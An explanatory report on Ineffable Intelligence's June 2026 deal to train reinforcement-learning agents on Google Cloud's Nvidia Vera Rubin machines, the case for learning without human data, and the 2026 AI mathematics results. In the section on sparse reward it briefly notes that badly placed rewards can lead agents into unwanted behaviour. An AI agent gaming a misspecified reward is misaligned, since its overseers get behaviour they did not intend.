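# Ineffable Intelligence's choice of Google Cloud and Nvidia Vera Rubin for training by reinforcement learning

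## The June 2026 agreement and the company behind it

Ineffable Intelligence is an artificial-intelligence company in London. Its founder and chief executive, David Silver, previously led the AlphaGo research at Google DeepMind, which produced the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. On 16 June 2026, at Google Cloud's summit in London, Ineffable and Google Cloud, which rents out Google's computing power, announced that the startup would train its AI on Google's machines. Those machines use Vera Rubin, the 2026 generation of AI hardware from the chip maker Nvidia.

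Ineffable wants to build what it calls a "superlearner", a system that would discover skills and knowledge from its own experience, from basic movement to new science, without human data. The method is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect more reward. Nobody has built a superlearner, and Ineffable has no product.

### What the two companies announced

Most of what the public knows about the contract comes from Google Cloud's press release, *Ineffable Intelligence Selects Google Cloud To Power Its Superintelligence Mission* (PR Newswire, 2026). Google becomes Ineffable's "preferred cloud partner", and Ineffable will deploy "one of the largest clusters of A5X". A5X is Google Cloud's name for the rental machines it runs on Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack-sized computer that links 72 GPUs (the chips that run neural networks) so they work closely together.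 Google also supplies the storage, the software and the network between the racks, and sells the package as the AI Hypercomputer.

Silver said that Ineffable had "evaluated the space" and found Google Cloud "the best fit for our reinforcement learning infrastructure". He said that raw computing power was not enough for training at this scale, which also needs hardware and software that work together. He described the goal as "first contact" with superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across most fields. Thomas Kurian, the chief executive of Google Cloud, said that Google's Jupiter data-centre network and its storage would let Ineffable's researchers concentrate on "breakthroughs, not bottlenecks".

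These statements come from a customer and a supplier on launch day, and neither man named a rival cloud, published a benchmark or mentioned a price. The technical reason in the release has more substance. A system that learns from experience has to produce that experience while it trains, so the same cluster must repeatedly run the network and update it, with fast connections between the two jobs. This differs from ordinary AI training, but it supports using tightly connected hardware in general and is not by itself a reason to choose Google.

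The two companies did not disclose how many GPUs Ineffable will use, what it will pay, how long the contract runs, where the cluster will be or when it will start running. The release's references to London concern Ineffable's offices and hiring, not the location of the hardware. The Next Web's *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* described Vera Rubin as "forthcoming" on the day of the announcement, so Ineffable was reserving machines before they were available. Without a GPU count and a contract length, outsiders can only estimate how much training the deal will buy.

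Press coverage made the agreement sound larger than the release does. *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, in Computer Weekly, calls Google the "exclusive infrastructure partner", while Google Cloud's release says "preferred". The release's word is more reliable, because Google Cloud would have had good reason to advertise an exclusive contract, and Computer Weekly gave no source for "exclusive". A preferred supplier ordinarily gets the first chance at a customer's business, but the customer can still buy elsewhere. Computer Weekly also wrote of one of the world's largest clusters of Vera Rubin GPUs. Google claimed only one of the largest clusters of A5X, its own product. That claim leaves out Vera Rubin machines in other companies' data centres and was not hard to meet in June 2026.

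Computer Weekly also calls Ineffable an "anti-LLM" developer. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that first learns to predict human text. Silver does think LLMs have a ceiling, but the label overstates his disagreement with them. He called them powerful in a 2025 podcast, while arguing that human knowledge constrains them, and his founding note for the company, dated 15 January 2026, described code and language generation as "in good hands" at other labs, according to FutureSearch's *In which domain will Ineffable Intelligence's first headline public result be*, a page of forecasts with a timeline of the company.

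### The company's first year

In *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*, Kahn (2026) found from the records of Companies House, the British business registry, that Geordie Rose, a Canadian entrepreneur and investor, rather than Silver, set up the company in November 2025. Silver became a director on 16 January 2026. About a month later Rose no longer had significant control over the shares, and he left the board in July. A spokesperson told Kahn that Rose was a friend who had helped Silver get the company running, and that Silver does not regard him as a cofounder.

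The delay fits the timing of Silver's departure from DeepMind. Kahn (2026) reported at the end of January, in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, that Silver had been on sabbatical and never formally returned. Silver joined DeepMind around its start in 2010 and worked on most of its well-known game-playing systems, including AlphaGo and, later, AlphaZero, which mastered chess, shogi and Go; AlphaStar, which beat top players of the video game StarCraft II; and MuZero, which learned games without being given the rules. He also worked on AlphaProof, a system for olympiad mathematics, and co-wrote the 2023 paper that introduced Google's Gemini models. He remains a professor at University College London.

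Ineffable Intelligence launched publicly on 27 April 2026. In *Move 37, Ten Years On* (2026), dated the same day, the venture firm Lightspeed announced that it was co-leading the company's first funding round, worth $1.1 billion. Sovereign AI (2026), the British government's AI fund, announced its own investment that month.

In May Ineffable and Nvidia announced that their engineers would work together on infrastructure for large-scale reinforcement learning. Nvidia described the task as building a pipeline that can keep such a system supplied with experience. Ordinary training uses a fixed dataset, whereas this system has to act, observe the result, score it and update itself in a tight loop, which puts a different strain on memory and on the links between chips. The engineers were to begin on Grace Blackwell, Nvidia's previous generation, and to be among the first to try Vera Rubin. Nvidia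 also warned that the work may need new network designs and training algorithms, because the experience is so unlike human language. The companies gave no sum of money or number of machines for the project. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the work "codesign", and Nvidia stands to learn from Ineffable what its later hardware should do well.

Ineffable had publicly committed engineers to Nvidia's hardware a month before it named a cloud provider, and The Next Web lists Nvidia among its backers. So the "rigorous evaluation" of the market that Google Cloud advertised was probably, in large part, a choice among companies able to rent out Vera Rubin. That earlier commitment may also help explain why Ineffable's contract with Google is for Nvidia's chips, even though Google makes its own AI chips, called TPUs. Neither company has said whether Ineffable considered TPUs.

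After the June agreement Ineffable said little until 7 September, when it confirmed that six people had joined with the title of cofounder. (Kahn's article on the hires puts the Google deal in July, as does FutureSearch's timeline; the release carries the date 16 June.)

| Cofounder | Earlier work | Role at Ineffable |
|---|---|---|
| Chris Apps | Research programme lead at DeepMind, including AlphaStar | "Mission acceleration" |
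| Wojciech Czarnecki | DeepMind researcher on systems with many agents, including AlphaStar | Leads the science team |
| Lasse Espeholt | DeepMind; Google's MetNet weather models | Compute, infrastructure and engineering strategy |
| Heather Gorham | Partner at Flying Fish, a venture firm that invested early in Ineffable | Compute, fundraising and operations |
| Alexandre Laterre | Head of research at InstaDeep, a London AI company | Leads research engineering |
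| Junhyuk Oh | Reinforcement-learning lead on AlphaStar | Leads reinforcement learning |

Constantin (2026) points out in *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it* that none of the six founded the company, and reads the list as the rebuilding of one DeepMind team, the AlphaStar group. That fits Apps, Czarnecki and Oh, but it misses that two of the six have "compute" in their job descriptions, which is the fact most relevant to the Google contract. Gorham helped to secure the deal, according to Kahn, after Flying Fish had made the first investment in Ineffable. Besides weather forecasting, Espeholt has worked on IMPALA and SEED RL, two systems for spreading reinforcement learning over many machines. In notes published with a podcast on 13 October, Sequoia Capital, another of the company's lead investors, traces Ineffable's plans for its cluster back to both systems. A chapter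 heading in the same notes, on "20 people and the compute-per-person ratio", suggests a very small staff for a cluster of this kind.

Ineffable may also use the machines to automate part of its own research. Kahn infers this from the appointment of Oh, who in 2025 was among the first researchers to use AI to discover new reinforcement-learning algorithms. The company has not confirmed it.

Silver and Espeholt gave their fullest public account of the plan so far on the October podcast. Silver predicted strong evidence for the approach within a year and superintelligence within three. FutureSearch reports that Ineffable expected its large Google Cloud cluster to be fully online around the end of 2026. "Fully" suggests delivery in stages, so part of the cluster may already be running, but neither company has announced that it is complete.

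There is also no research result to judge. On 18 November Silver spoke at Slush, a start-up conference in Helsinki, and repeated that the company would work in simulation first and aim for discoveries that people would recognise as scientific or technological. A week later FutureSearch still found no technical paper or benchmark score from Ineffable. FutureSearch gives a 22% chance that none of the company's work will qualify as a headline public result by the end of 2028. The lack of published results is not much evidence either way, because the lab was a year old and still waiting for its main computer.

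### Learning from reward and learning from text

In reinforcement learning, the agent is the system that observes, acts and learns. Its environment is what it acts on, such as a board game, a simulated world or a real laboratory. At each step the agent receives an observation and takes an action, and the environment returns a new observation and a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network that takes in the observation and outputs a probability for each available action.

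The latest reward is a poor guide on its own, because a good move may pay off only much later. The agent therefore trains to maximise the discounted return, a sum of all the rewards still to come in which later rewards count for less. With r₁ for the next reward, r₂ for the one after it and so on, the return G is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose that an agent has three steps left and two plans open to it. It can take a small prize at once, for rewards of 5, 0 and 0, or hold out for a bigger one, for rewards of 0, 0 and 10. With γ at 0.9 the quick plan has a return of 5. The patient plan has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10, or 8.1, and is the better of the two. With γ at 0.5 the patient plan shrinks to 0.25 × 10, or 2.5, and the quick one wins. The environment and the rewards are the same in both cases; the designer's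 choice of γ has reversed the answer.

Discounting also keeps the return finite in a task without an end, where the plain sum of rewards can grow without limit. If the agent earns 1 at every step forever, a γ of 0.9 gives a return of 10. A game of Go ends, so designers can leave out the discount and give a single reward for the win or loss. Choosing γ is harder when an agent's useful discoveries lie far off. Even at γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away keeps less than a ten-thousandth of its value. Moving γ closer to 1 preserves more of that value but makes it harder to tell which of the thousand actions led to the reward.

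Training usually begins with a policy that acts roughly at random. Suppose the agent in the example, with γ at 0.9, tries each plan half the time. Its average return is 6.55. The patient plan returns 1.55 more than that average and the quick plan 1.55 less, so a typical learning algorithm adjusts the network to make the patient plan more probable and the quick one less so. The agent then uses the new policy to gather more experience in the environment, and the cycle repeats. This works only if the agent has tried the patient plan at least once. If it finds the larger prize once in a million attempts, somebody has to pay for the computing time of about a million attempts before there is anything to reinforce.

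An LLM, by contrast, starts with pre-training, the largest part of its training, in which it learns to predict each next word in a huge fixed collection of text. More precisely, it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The correct answer at every position is already in the text. If the network gives the true next word a probability of 0.25, its error, usually measured as the negative natural logarithm of that probability, is about 1.39. Training adjusts the network to raise the probability, and at 0.5 the error would be about 0.69. People wrote the text beforehand, so the network's guesses don't affect what it reads next.

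Reinforcement learning comes afterwards, in post-training. People rate the model's answers, sometimes with only a thumbs up or thumbs down, as Kahn describes, and the model learns to produce answers that rate well. Developers also reward models automatically where a program can check the work, as with a calculation or a piece of code. The leading LLM developers therefore use a great deal of reinforcement learning too, but they apply it to a pre-trained model. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin give Sequoia's summary of the superlearner as "No pre-training." An LLM can already write a plausible proof or program when its reinforcement learning begins, whereas a superlearner would have to find its first useful action by chance.

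## Choosing to learn without human data

Ineffable needs a cluster that can generate experience because Silver has chosen not to train on text that people have already written, which would be cheaper. Silver and Sutton (2025) made most of the case for this choice in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a year before the company's launch. Richard Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning and a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize.

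### The case against human data

They first argued that AI developers had already used up, or would soon use up, most of the human data in mathematics, coding and science that was good enough to improve a strong system. They said the resulting slowdown in progress was demonstrable but gave no figures. More text would not be enough in any case, because human text does not contain proofs that nobody has found yet.

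Human judgement limits a system too. Suppose an expert scores an AI's research proposals and the AI learns to write ones that score well. A proposal that would work but looks foolish to the expert gets a low score, so training makes similar proposals rarer. Silver and Sutton called this limit an "impenetrable ceiling". They wanted "grounded" rewards instead, which measure what happens after the agent acts, such as the strength of a new material or a student's exam result. People can also supply grounded rewards, for example by reporting how a cake tasted rather than judging its recipe on paper.

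A system therefore needs data that improves as the system gets stronger. Its own experience provides this, since a better player in a game meets harder positions. Silver and Sutton imagined agents that learn over months or years instead of within one conversation, act through instruments and computers as well as dialogue, and plan in ways that need not resemble human reasoning.

In April 2026, Silver said in WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path* that the attempt to reach superintelligence through LLMs would fail. He compared human data to a fossil fuel, which had provided "an amazing shortcut", and self-taught systems to a renewable one. He said that an LLM released in a past society that believed the earth was flat, with no way to interact with the world, would go on believing in a flat earth even if it kept improving its own code.

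The system in this story has false books and no means of checking them. A superlearner locked in the same room would be worse off, because it would have nothing to learn from. If somebody gave the LLM a telescope, or a harbour where it could watch ships disappear below the horizon, we could no longer tell from the story what it would conclude. So the thought experiment is a good argument for contact with the world, but it does not show that a system should avoid reading the books first. The 2025 essay had a more careful version, in which an agent trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago explains physics by spirits and one trained on the thought of 300 years ago explains it in Newton's terms. People got past each way of thinking through experiments, but they also read their predecessors.

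In their essay, Silver and Sutton predicted that agents would learn "predominantly" from experience, but they did not call for giving up pre-training, and they noted in a footnote that experience and human data "are not exact opposites". They explained that researchers turned to human data because the game-playing agents of the 2010s mastered closed problems with a precise reward but never made the step to open-ended ones, whereas LLMs gained their breadth from text. Huang and Lin's "No pre-training" is a much stronger position. Index Ventures, another of the company's investors, takes an equally strong one in *The Superlearner*, arguing that human knowledge itself is the ceiling on intelligence.

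### Go with and without human games

Silver's best evidence for learning without human data comes from his own work. The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol first learned to predict the moves of strong human players from about 30 million positions, then improved by self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), by Silver, Schrittwieser, Simonyan and colleagues, introduced AlphaGo Zero, which trained without any human games. It started with only the rules of Go and played its first moves at random.

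AlphaGo Zero's network looks at a position and produces two things: a probability p for each possible move, and a forecast v of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Before each move the program also runs a search, 1,600 simulated continuations that the network guides. The search ends with its own probabilities π for the moves, and these are usually better than the network's first guess. When the game is over, the true result z is 1 or −1. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

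loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p

where the sum runs over the moves, and a small extra term keeps the network's weights from growing too large. The first part penalises wrong forecasts. The second pulls the network's probabilities towards the search's. If the network gave a move 0.1 and the search gave it 0.6, training raises the network's figure towards 0.6. The next search then starts from a better guess and finds better moves still. The search has taken over the job that human experts did for the earlier program, and unlike the experts it improves every day.

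After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. The team also trained a network of the same design solely to imitate human games. That network predicted professionals' moves better, but the self-taught one was beating it within 24 hours. A longer run with a larger network took 40 days and 29 million games. The table gives each program's strength in Elo, a rating scale on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

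| Program | Start of its training | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | Human games | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Human games | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (2017) | Human games | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day run | Random play | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Zero's Elo rating is 327 points higher than AlphaGo Master's, which implies an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−327/400)), or about 87%. It won 89 of the 100 games in their match.

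The experiment is strong evidence that self-play beats imitation alone, but weaker evidence that human data imposes a ceiling. AlphaGo Master began with human games and kept some hand-designed inputs, so nobody can say how much of the 327-point gap is due to the human games. Master was also already far better than people, having won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. Even move 37 against Lee, which came to stand for machine creativity, was played by a program that began by imitating humans. AlphaGo estimated the chance that a human would play it at about one in 10,000. WIRED wrote that AlphaGo "taught itself" the game, which is true only of its successor.

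Go is also unusually well suited to this method. The search that replaced the human teachers needs a perfect simulation of any continuation and an undisputed winner in every game, and the program had both in Go.

People still wrote the rule that AlphaGo Zero used to update its network. *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar, Kemaev and colleagues, Nature, 2025) showed that a computer could also find such a rule, using a method called DiscoRL. Silver was the paper's senior author, and Oh is now at Ineffable.

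DiscoRL learns at two levels. Many agents play video games, and each agent's network produces a policy and extra predictions with no preset meaning. A meta-network takes these outputs and the rewards and sets targets, and the agents adjust towards them. The researchers then trace how the targets changed the agents' later rewards, and adjust the meta-network so that its next targets lead to higher rewards. Over many rounds the meta-network becomes a learning algorithm that can define new quantities for the agents to predict.

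Disco57, the rule the team discovered by training on 57 Atari games, outperformed every published hand-designed rule on those games, including the one in Silver's own MuZero. It also beat them on ProcGen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels that were not used in its discovery. When the team used 103 environments instead of 57, the new rule did better on still other tasks, so more varied training environments helped. This is relevant to Ineffable, which could use both more environments and more computing power. But the agents were still playing games that people had designed and scored, and the team did not compare them with LLMs. DiscoRL is a good reason to expect a lab that trains without human data to improve its algorithms, but it has little bearing on whether such a lab needs human text.

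### Two successes that used human data

StarCraft II was harder for the same researchers. A player has to build an economy and an army over thousands of steps, with about 10²⁶ possible actions at each one, and learns only at the end who won. A random policy almost never does anything worth reinforcing, so Vinyals, Babuschkin, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, first trained AlphaStar's network to imitate good human players from 971,000 recorded games. That alone made it better than about 84% of ranked players. Reinforcement learning in a league of competing agents then made it better than 99.8% of them.

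The team kept using human data after the first stage, penalising agents for straying too far from humanlike play and rewarding them for following opening strategies taken from human games. A variant trained without any human data was far weaker. Silver was the paper's senior author and three of his later cofounders at Ineffable were coauthors, so the company's founders have direct experience of this problem.

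OpenAI Five, OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2, is a partial example of learning from scratch in another long and complicated game. In the same year, it beat the world champions without having seen a human game, but its designers had given it rewards for intermediate achievements and scripted some of its decisions, such as which items to buy. Both teams therefore relied on human knowledge to get through the early stage, when random play achieves almost nothing, though OpenAI put that knowledge into the reward rather than the training data.

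Silver and Sutton chose AlphaProof to show that the era of experience had begun. They wrote that it was given about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more. It worked in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The reward for a valid proof, like the reward for a win at Go, therefore doesn't depend on human opinion.

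*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (2025), by Hubert, Mehta, Sartran and colleagues, later described AlphaProof in full, also in Nature. The system's network had three billion parameters and was pre-trained on roughly 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text. It was then trained on about 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib, a volunteer-written library of Lean proofs. An LLM translated about a million human-written problems into some 80 million formal statements for practice. Reinforcement learning began only after these steps, with the system trying to prove or disprove the statements and the checker providing the reward.

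At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry. Together with a separate geometry system, it scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal, though it took days on problems that contestants had to solve in hours. Silver and Sutton were right that most of its proofs came from experience, but people supplied the Lean language, its library and the problems. Lean's grammar is so strict that random typing would seldom produce even one line it accepts. AlphaProof is evidence for an era of experience that begins with pre-training, a step Ineffable has chosen to skip.

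The essay's other example also began with pre-training. Silver and Sutton quoted the Chinese lab DeepSeek on "the power and beauty of reinforcement learning". DeepSeek had taken an LLM pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens and rewarded it for correct answers to mathematics and coding problems, without showing it any worked solutions at that stage. Its score on a US olympiad qualifying exam rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

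### The dispute over what reinforcement learning adds

DeepSeek's result has two possible explanations. Reinforcement learning may have given the model new abilities, or it may have made the model more reliable at things it could already do on a lucky attempt. Yue, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and visual reasoning, and gave both versions many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then

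pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

for that problem, and researchers average this over the whole test.

Reinforcement learning can make a model more dependable but narrower, as a hypothetical test with two problems illustrates. Before reinforcement learning, the base model solves the easy problem half the time and the hard one 2% of the time. Afterward, the model solves the easy one 95% of the time and never solves the hard one. On a single attempt at each problem, the trained model averages 47.5%, compared with 26% for the base model. With 256 attempts, the base model is almost certain to solve both, averaging 99.7%, while the trained model can't exceed 50%.

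Yue and colleagues repeatedly found that the trained models solved more problems on the first attempt, but the base models caught up and passed them as the number of attempts grew. On one set of quantitative problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more than its trained version at 128 attempts. The base models also already gave a reasonable probability to the trained models' correct solutions. By contrast, a model that learned from a stronger model's worked answers gained the ability to solve new problems. Yue and colleagues concluded that the reinforcement learning of the time mostly sharpened abilities the models already had from pre-training.

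Critics questioned both the measure and the amount of training. Wen, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, objected that a model given hundreds of attempts can reach a correct answer through bad reasoning. When they counted only correct answers with sound reasoning, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model at every number of attempts (k) they tried on recent olympiad qualifying exams. Yue's team had anticipated this objection and checked some of the hardest problems by hand, finding that the base model usually had at least one sound solution. But they checked only a small sample, so the objection still applies to the rest.

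Liu, Diao, Lu and colleagues (2025), at Nvidia, argued in *ProRL* that other researchers had stopped training too early. They trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 varied problems, including logic puzzles, with safeguards to keep it from collapsing into a few habits. On some tasks, the trained model solved problems that the base model had failed on every attempt. The gains were largest where the base model had been weakest. In areas it already knew well, training sometimes produced only the sharpening that Yue had described. Yuan, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested this more cleanly with invented text operations that no training text could have contained. A model that knew the single operations and practised combining two of them by reinforcement learning could then handle longer combinations.

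On balance, the replies show that reinforcement learning can add abilities to an LLM, and Yue's work shows that in 2025 it often didn't. These findings have opposite implications for Ineffable. If pre-training confines an LLM to paths that resemble human text, Silver has a reason to do without it. Yue and colleagues noted that AlphaGo Zero had no pre-training to limit it in this way. But they also pointed out that LLM developers accept the limitation because there are so many possible texts that an agent without pre-training would hardly ever produce one worth rewarding.

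### The mathematics results of 2026

Open problems can settle whether an LLM-based system can discover something that nobody knows, which small models and school competitions could not. In 2026 such systems solved a great many open problems. On 20 May OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, which the mathematician Paul Erdős had proposed in 1946. Quanta Magazine called it the first historically significant proof from an AI model and innovative for its use of ideas from a distant field, although mathematicians substantially improved on it within weeks. A few days after the announcement, DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus settled nine more of Erdős's problems with proofs in Lean, according to *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* by Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin whose blog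 followed the whole sequence of results.

By August OpenAI had announced ten more major results. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026), the leading mathematician Timothy Gowers noticed that almost all of the famous ones were counterexamples. He did not think LLMs could only find counterexamples, but the pattern could have a modest explanation. LLMs work fast and draw on a wide literature, so they may be finding odd objects that people have overlooked.

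That explanation did not last. On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 problems, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. For many optimisation problems, a standard method gets fairly close to the best answer, within a known limit. The conjecture implies that doing even slightly better is NP-hard, or roughly as hard as a huge class of problems with no known fast method. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reported that the proof came with a Lean certificate and that many specialists had doubted the conjecture. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had spent much of her career working towards a proof. She found the paper horribly written and could read it only with an AI's help. She wrote that its central construction was "a completely new bizarre code", unlike the ones her field had been using, and called the approach alien.

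Silver and Sutton believed that a system that learned to think for itself would reason in ways unlike ours, while an agent trained to imitate people would inherit their mistakes. But on a question where the human experts disagreed, a model from a company that builds LLMs produced an argument that was both strange and correct, which is the sort of thing people used to say about AlphaGo's move 37.

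Most of the October results came from one prompt to one AI agent, according to Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* put the average computing effort per problem at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The discoveries are therefore hard to explain as luck over a huge number of attempts, at least after training.

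In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which implies the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Aaronson (2026) reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean. Three days later Anthropic and then OpenAI released separate proofs of Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. Aaronson (2026) notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the two proofs reach different bounds. By then two laboratories could produce such proofs, so the ability no longer depended on one company's secret methods.

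The result most relevant to the flat-earth story came on 24 November. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n^ω steps, and computer scientists had been trying to find the exponent ω since the late 1960s. The schoolbook method gives 3. Many experts were sure that ω was 2, and Aaronson remembers colleagues expressing "extreme confidence" in it. OpenAI's October release included a method with exponent 9/4, and its November paper proved that no method can do better. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote that he had expected proving ω is greater than 2 to be about as hard as P versus NP.

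So a system disproved a view that it had presumably read many people state with confidence. The parallel with the flat earth is imperfect, because the experts knew that ω = 2 was a guess, and some, including Aaronson, doubted it. The October release included a similar case, a positive answer to a question about quantum computers that Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg had posed in 2007. Most researchers had expected a negative answer. At least in mathematics, training on human text does not stop a system from contradicting human opinion.

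September's most famous result is weaker evidence. OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time, settling one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) credits an internal system, and the company said that its agents needed about 88 hours. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on related problems with Alpöge. Scientific American reported his allegation that rumours of their method reached OpenAI before they could publish. Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) quotes Buckmaster's account of asking OpenAI whether it had trained the model on his sessions with its coding tool. He says OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but did not answer his question about training. The proof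 is sound either way, but if people's unpublished ideas did reach the model, the result is a poor test of discovery without human help. The dispute does not affect the Unique Games proof or the value of ω.

### What defenders can still say

The essay said that the kind of reinforcement learning LLM developers used had left agents unable to "go beyond existing human knowledge". This is false for mathematics if it describes the systems of 2026, but it may still be true if limited to models that imitate text or please human raters, because nobody has shown that such models can prove open conjectures.

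Defenders can fairly argue that the new systems belong to the era of experience, because the program-checked rewards that LLM developers use are grounded in Silver and Sutton's sense. Sutton himself said in June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, that discovery takes variation, evaluation and the retention of what works. A model that only generates text lacks evaluation, but he accepted that systems which add it through search, tests or a proof checker are capable of "true discovery". His examples included AlphaProof and Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code.

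This defence supports the essay but weakens what Silver told WIRED. The LLM companies that he expected to fail were already using reinforcement learning on a large scale. If their success counts as evidence for learning from experience, then pre-training did not prevent that success, and a new company has less reason to avoid pre-training. OpenAI has not said how it trained the model behind the October results, so outsiders can't tell how much came from training on text and how much from reinforcement learning. Nor has anyone trained a system of similar size on the same mathematics without any text, which would help separate the two.

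A narrower defence is that mathematics is a special case. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) conceded in January that LLMs could plausibly deduce theorems from established premises, but denied that they could get from experience to new premises. Tom Zahavy works at Google DeepMind and was part of the AlphaProof team. His example is Einstein's general relativity, which came from very little data. He thinks an LLM that had Einstein's assumptions might derive the consequences, but would not have thought of the assumptions. The Unique Games proof needed a new construction, so "deduction" describes it only very loosely, but the question and its terms already existed. The mathematics results therefore don't test Zahavy's claim about new premises.

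The sociologist Harry Collins makes a similar distinction in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*. He accepts that computers can discover things in closed settings with clean data or fixed rules, even things that people can't. Frontier science is different, he argues, because scientists must first agree on what counts as data, which they do by talking and working together. If Collins is right, Ineffable faces a harder problem than the LLM companies, because Silver plans to start in simulations, which are closed settings, and his system won't have learned the language scientists use to reach that agreement.

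Sutton's view is also awkward for the company. He now has his own laboratory, Oak Lab, and he and his cofounder argue in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that the world is far more complex than any simulator, so an agent has to keep learning after it leaves one. His low estimate of LLMs, which he puts at roughly a quarter of intelligence, gives no special support to a superlearner that begins learning in simulation.

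Many researchers hold a position between Silver's and the one he rejects. In *Richard Sutton* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Sutton that LLMs could be the foundation for learning from experience. Sutton regards LLMs as a dead end. The Decoder reported that some researchers at DeepMind, and many at Anthropic and OpenAI, still expected LLMs to advance much further, and the 2026 results have strengthened their case considerably. Patel's combination has the advantage of starting with a policy good enough to earn some reward, as AlphaStar and AlphaProof did, and it is compatible with nearly everything in the 2025 essay.

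The best remaining argument for starting without human data is that such data may limit a system later by more than it helps at first. AlphaGo Zero's 327-point Elo lead over AlphaGo Master hints at this, as does the narrowing that Yue and colleagues measured in LLMs. So far, Ineffable is giving up a large, proven head start for an advantage that researchers have seen only in games and small LLMs, not in systems working on open scientific questions.

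## Building simulated worlds and rewards

Ineffable intends its system to learn from simulated worlds instead of human data, but it has said very little about them. Silver told WIRED in April 2026 that he would place agents in simulations, where they would learn to achieve goals and work together. The magazine called him "cagey" about what the simulations might look like. Sonya Huang of Sequoia said in the same article that the growing sophistication of simulations had helped to convince her of Silver's approach, but she didn't name any.

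Fast AI Jobs' *Member of Technical Staff, Simulated Universes* (2026), on a site that collects vacancies, showed three open roles at Ineffable in November, all in London. They were called "Simulated Universes", "Research" and "Platform". The site files the first under software engineering and does not describe the work. Still, Ineffable has a separate role for simulation despite having at most 50 employees, and the plural "Universes" suggests that it wants many simulated worlds.

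A simulated universe could be a hand-written physics engine, a game generated by a program, or a neural network trained to imitate the real world. Ineffable's agents will face the same difficulties whichever it builds.

### Sparse reward, exploration and the gap with reality

In most worlds, unlike Go, an agent that acts at random earns nothing at all, for a very long time. Suppose that it must make 20 choices in a row, each between left and right, and gets a reward only if all 20 are correct. It succeeds with probability

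(1/2)²⁰ = 1/1,048,576

so it needs about a million attempts on average. Even after a million attempts, there is a 37–39% chance that it has not succeeded once. Every failed attempt earns the same zero, so the learning algorithm has no reason to prefer one choice to another. With 30 choices instead of 20, the agent needs about a billion attempts.

Designers can help by rewarding partial progress. If each correct choice earns a reward, the agent needs at most two tries per choice, or 40 in all. But designers must know the route to place rewards along it, and nobody knows the route to an undiscovered material or theorem. Badly placed rewards can also lead to unwanted behaviour.

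A million attempts at 20 choices each require 20 million choices. A simulator that handles 1,000 choices a second would process them in about six hours, while a laboratory that needs a minute for each would take about 38 years. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) presents this difference in speed as the main argument for simulation. In machine-learning engineering, a single action, such as training a model, can take days, and checking a scientific discovery can take months, so reinforcement learning that depends on millions of such actions is impractical.

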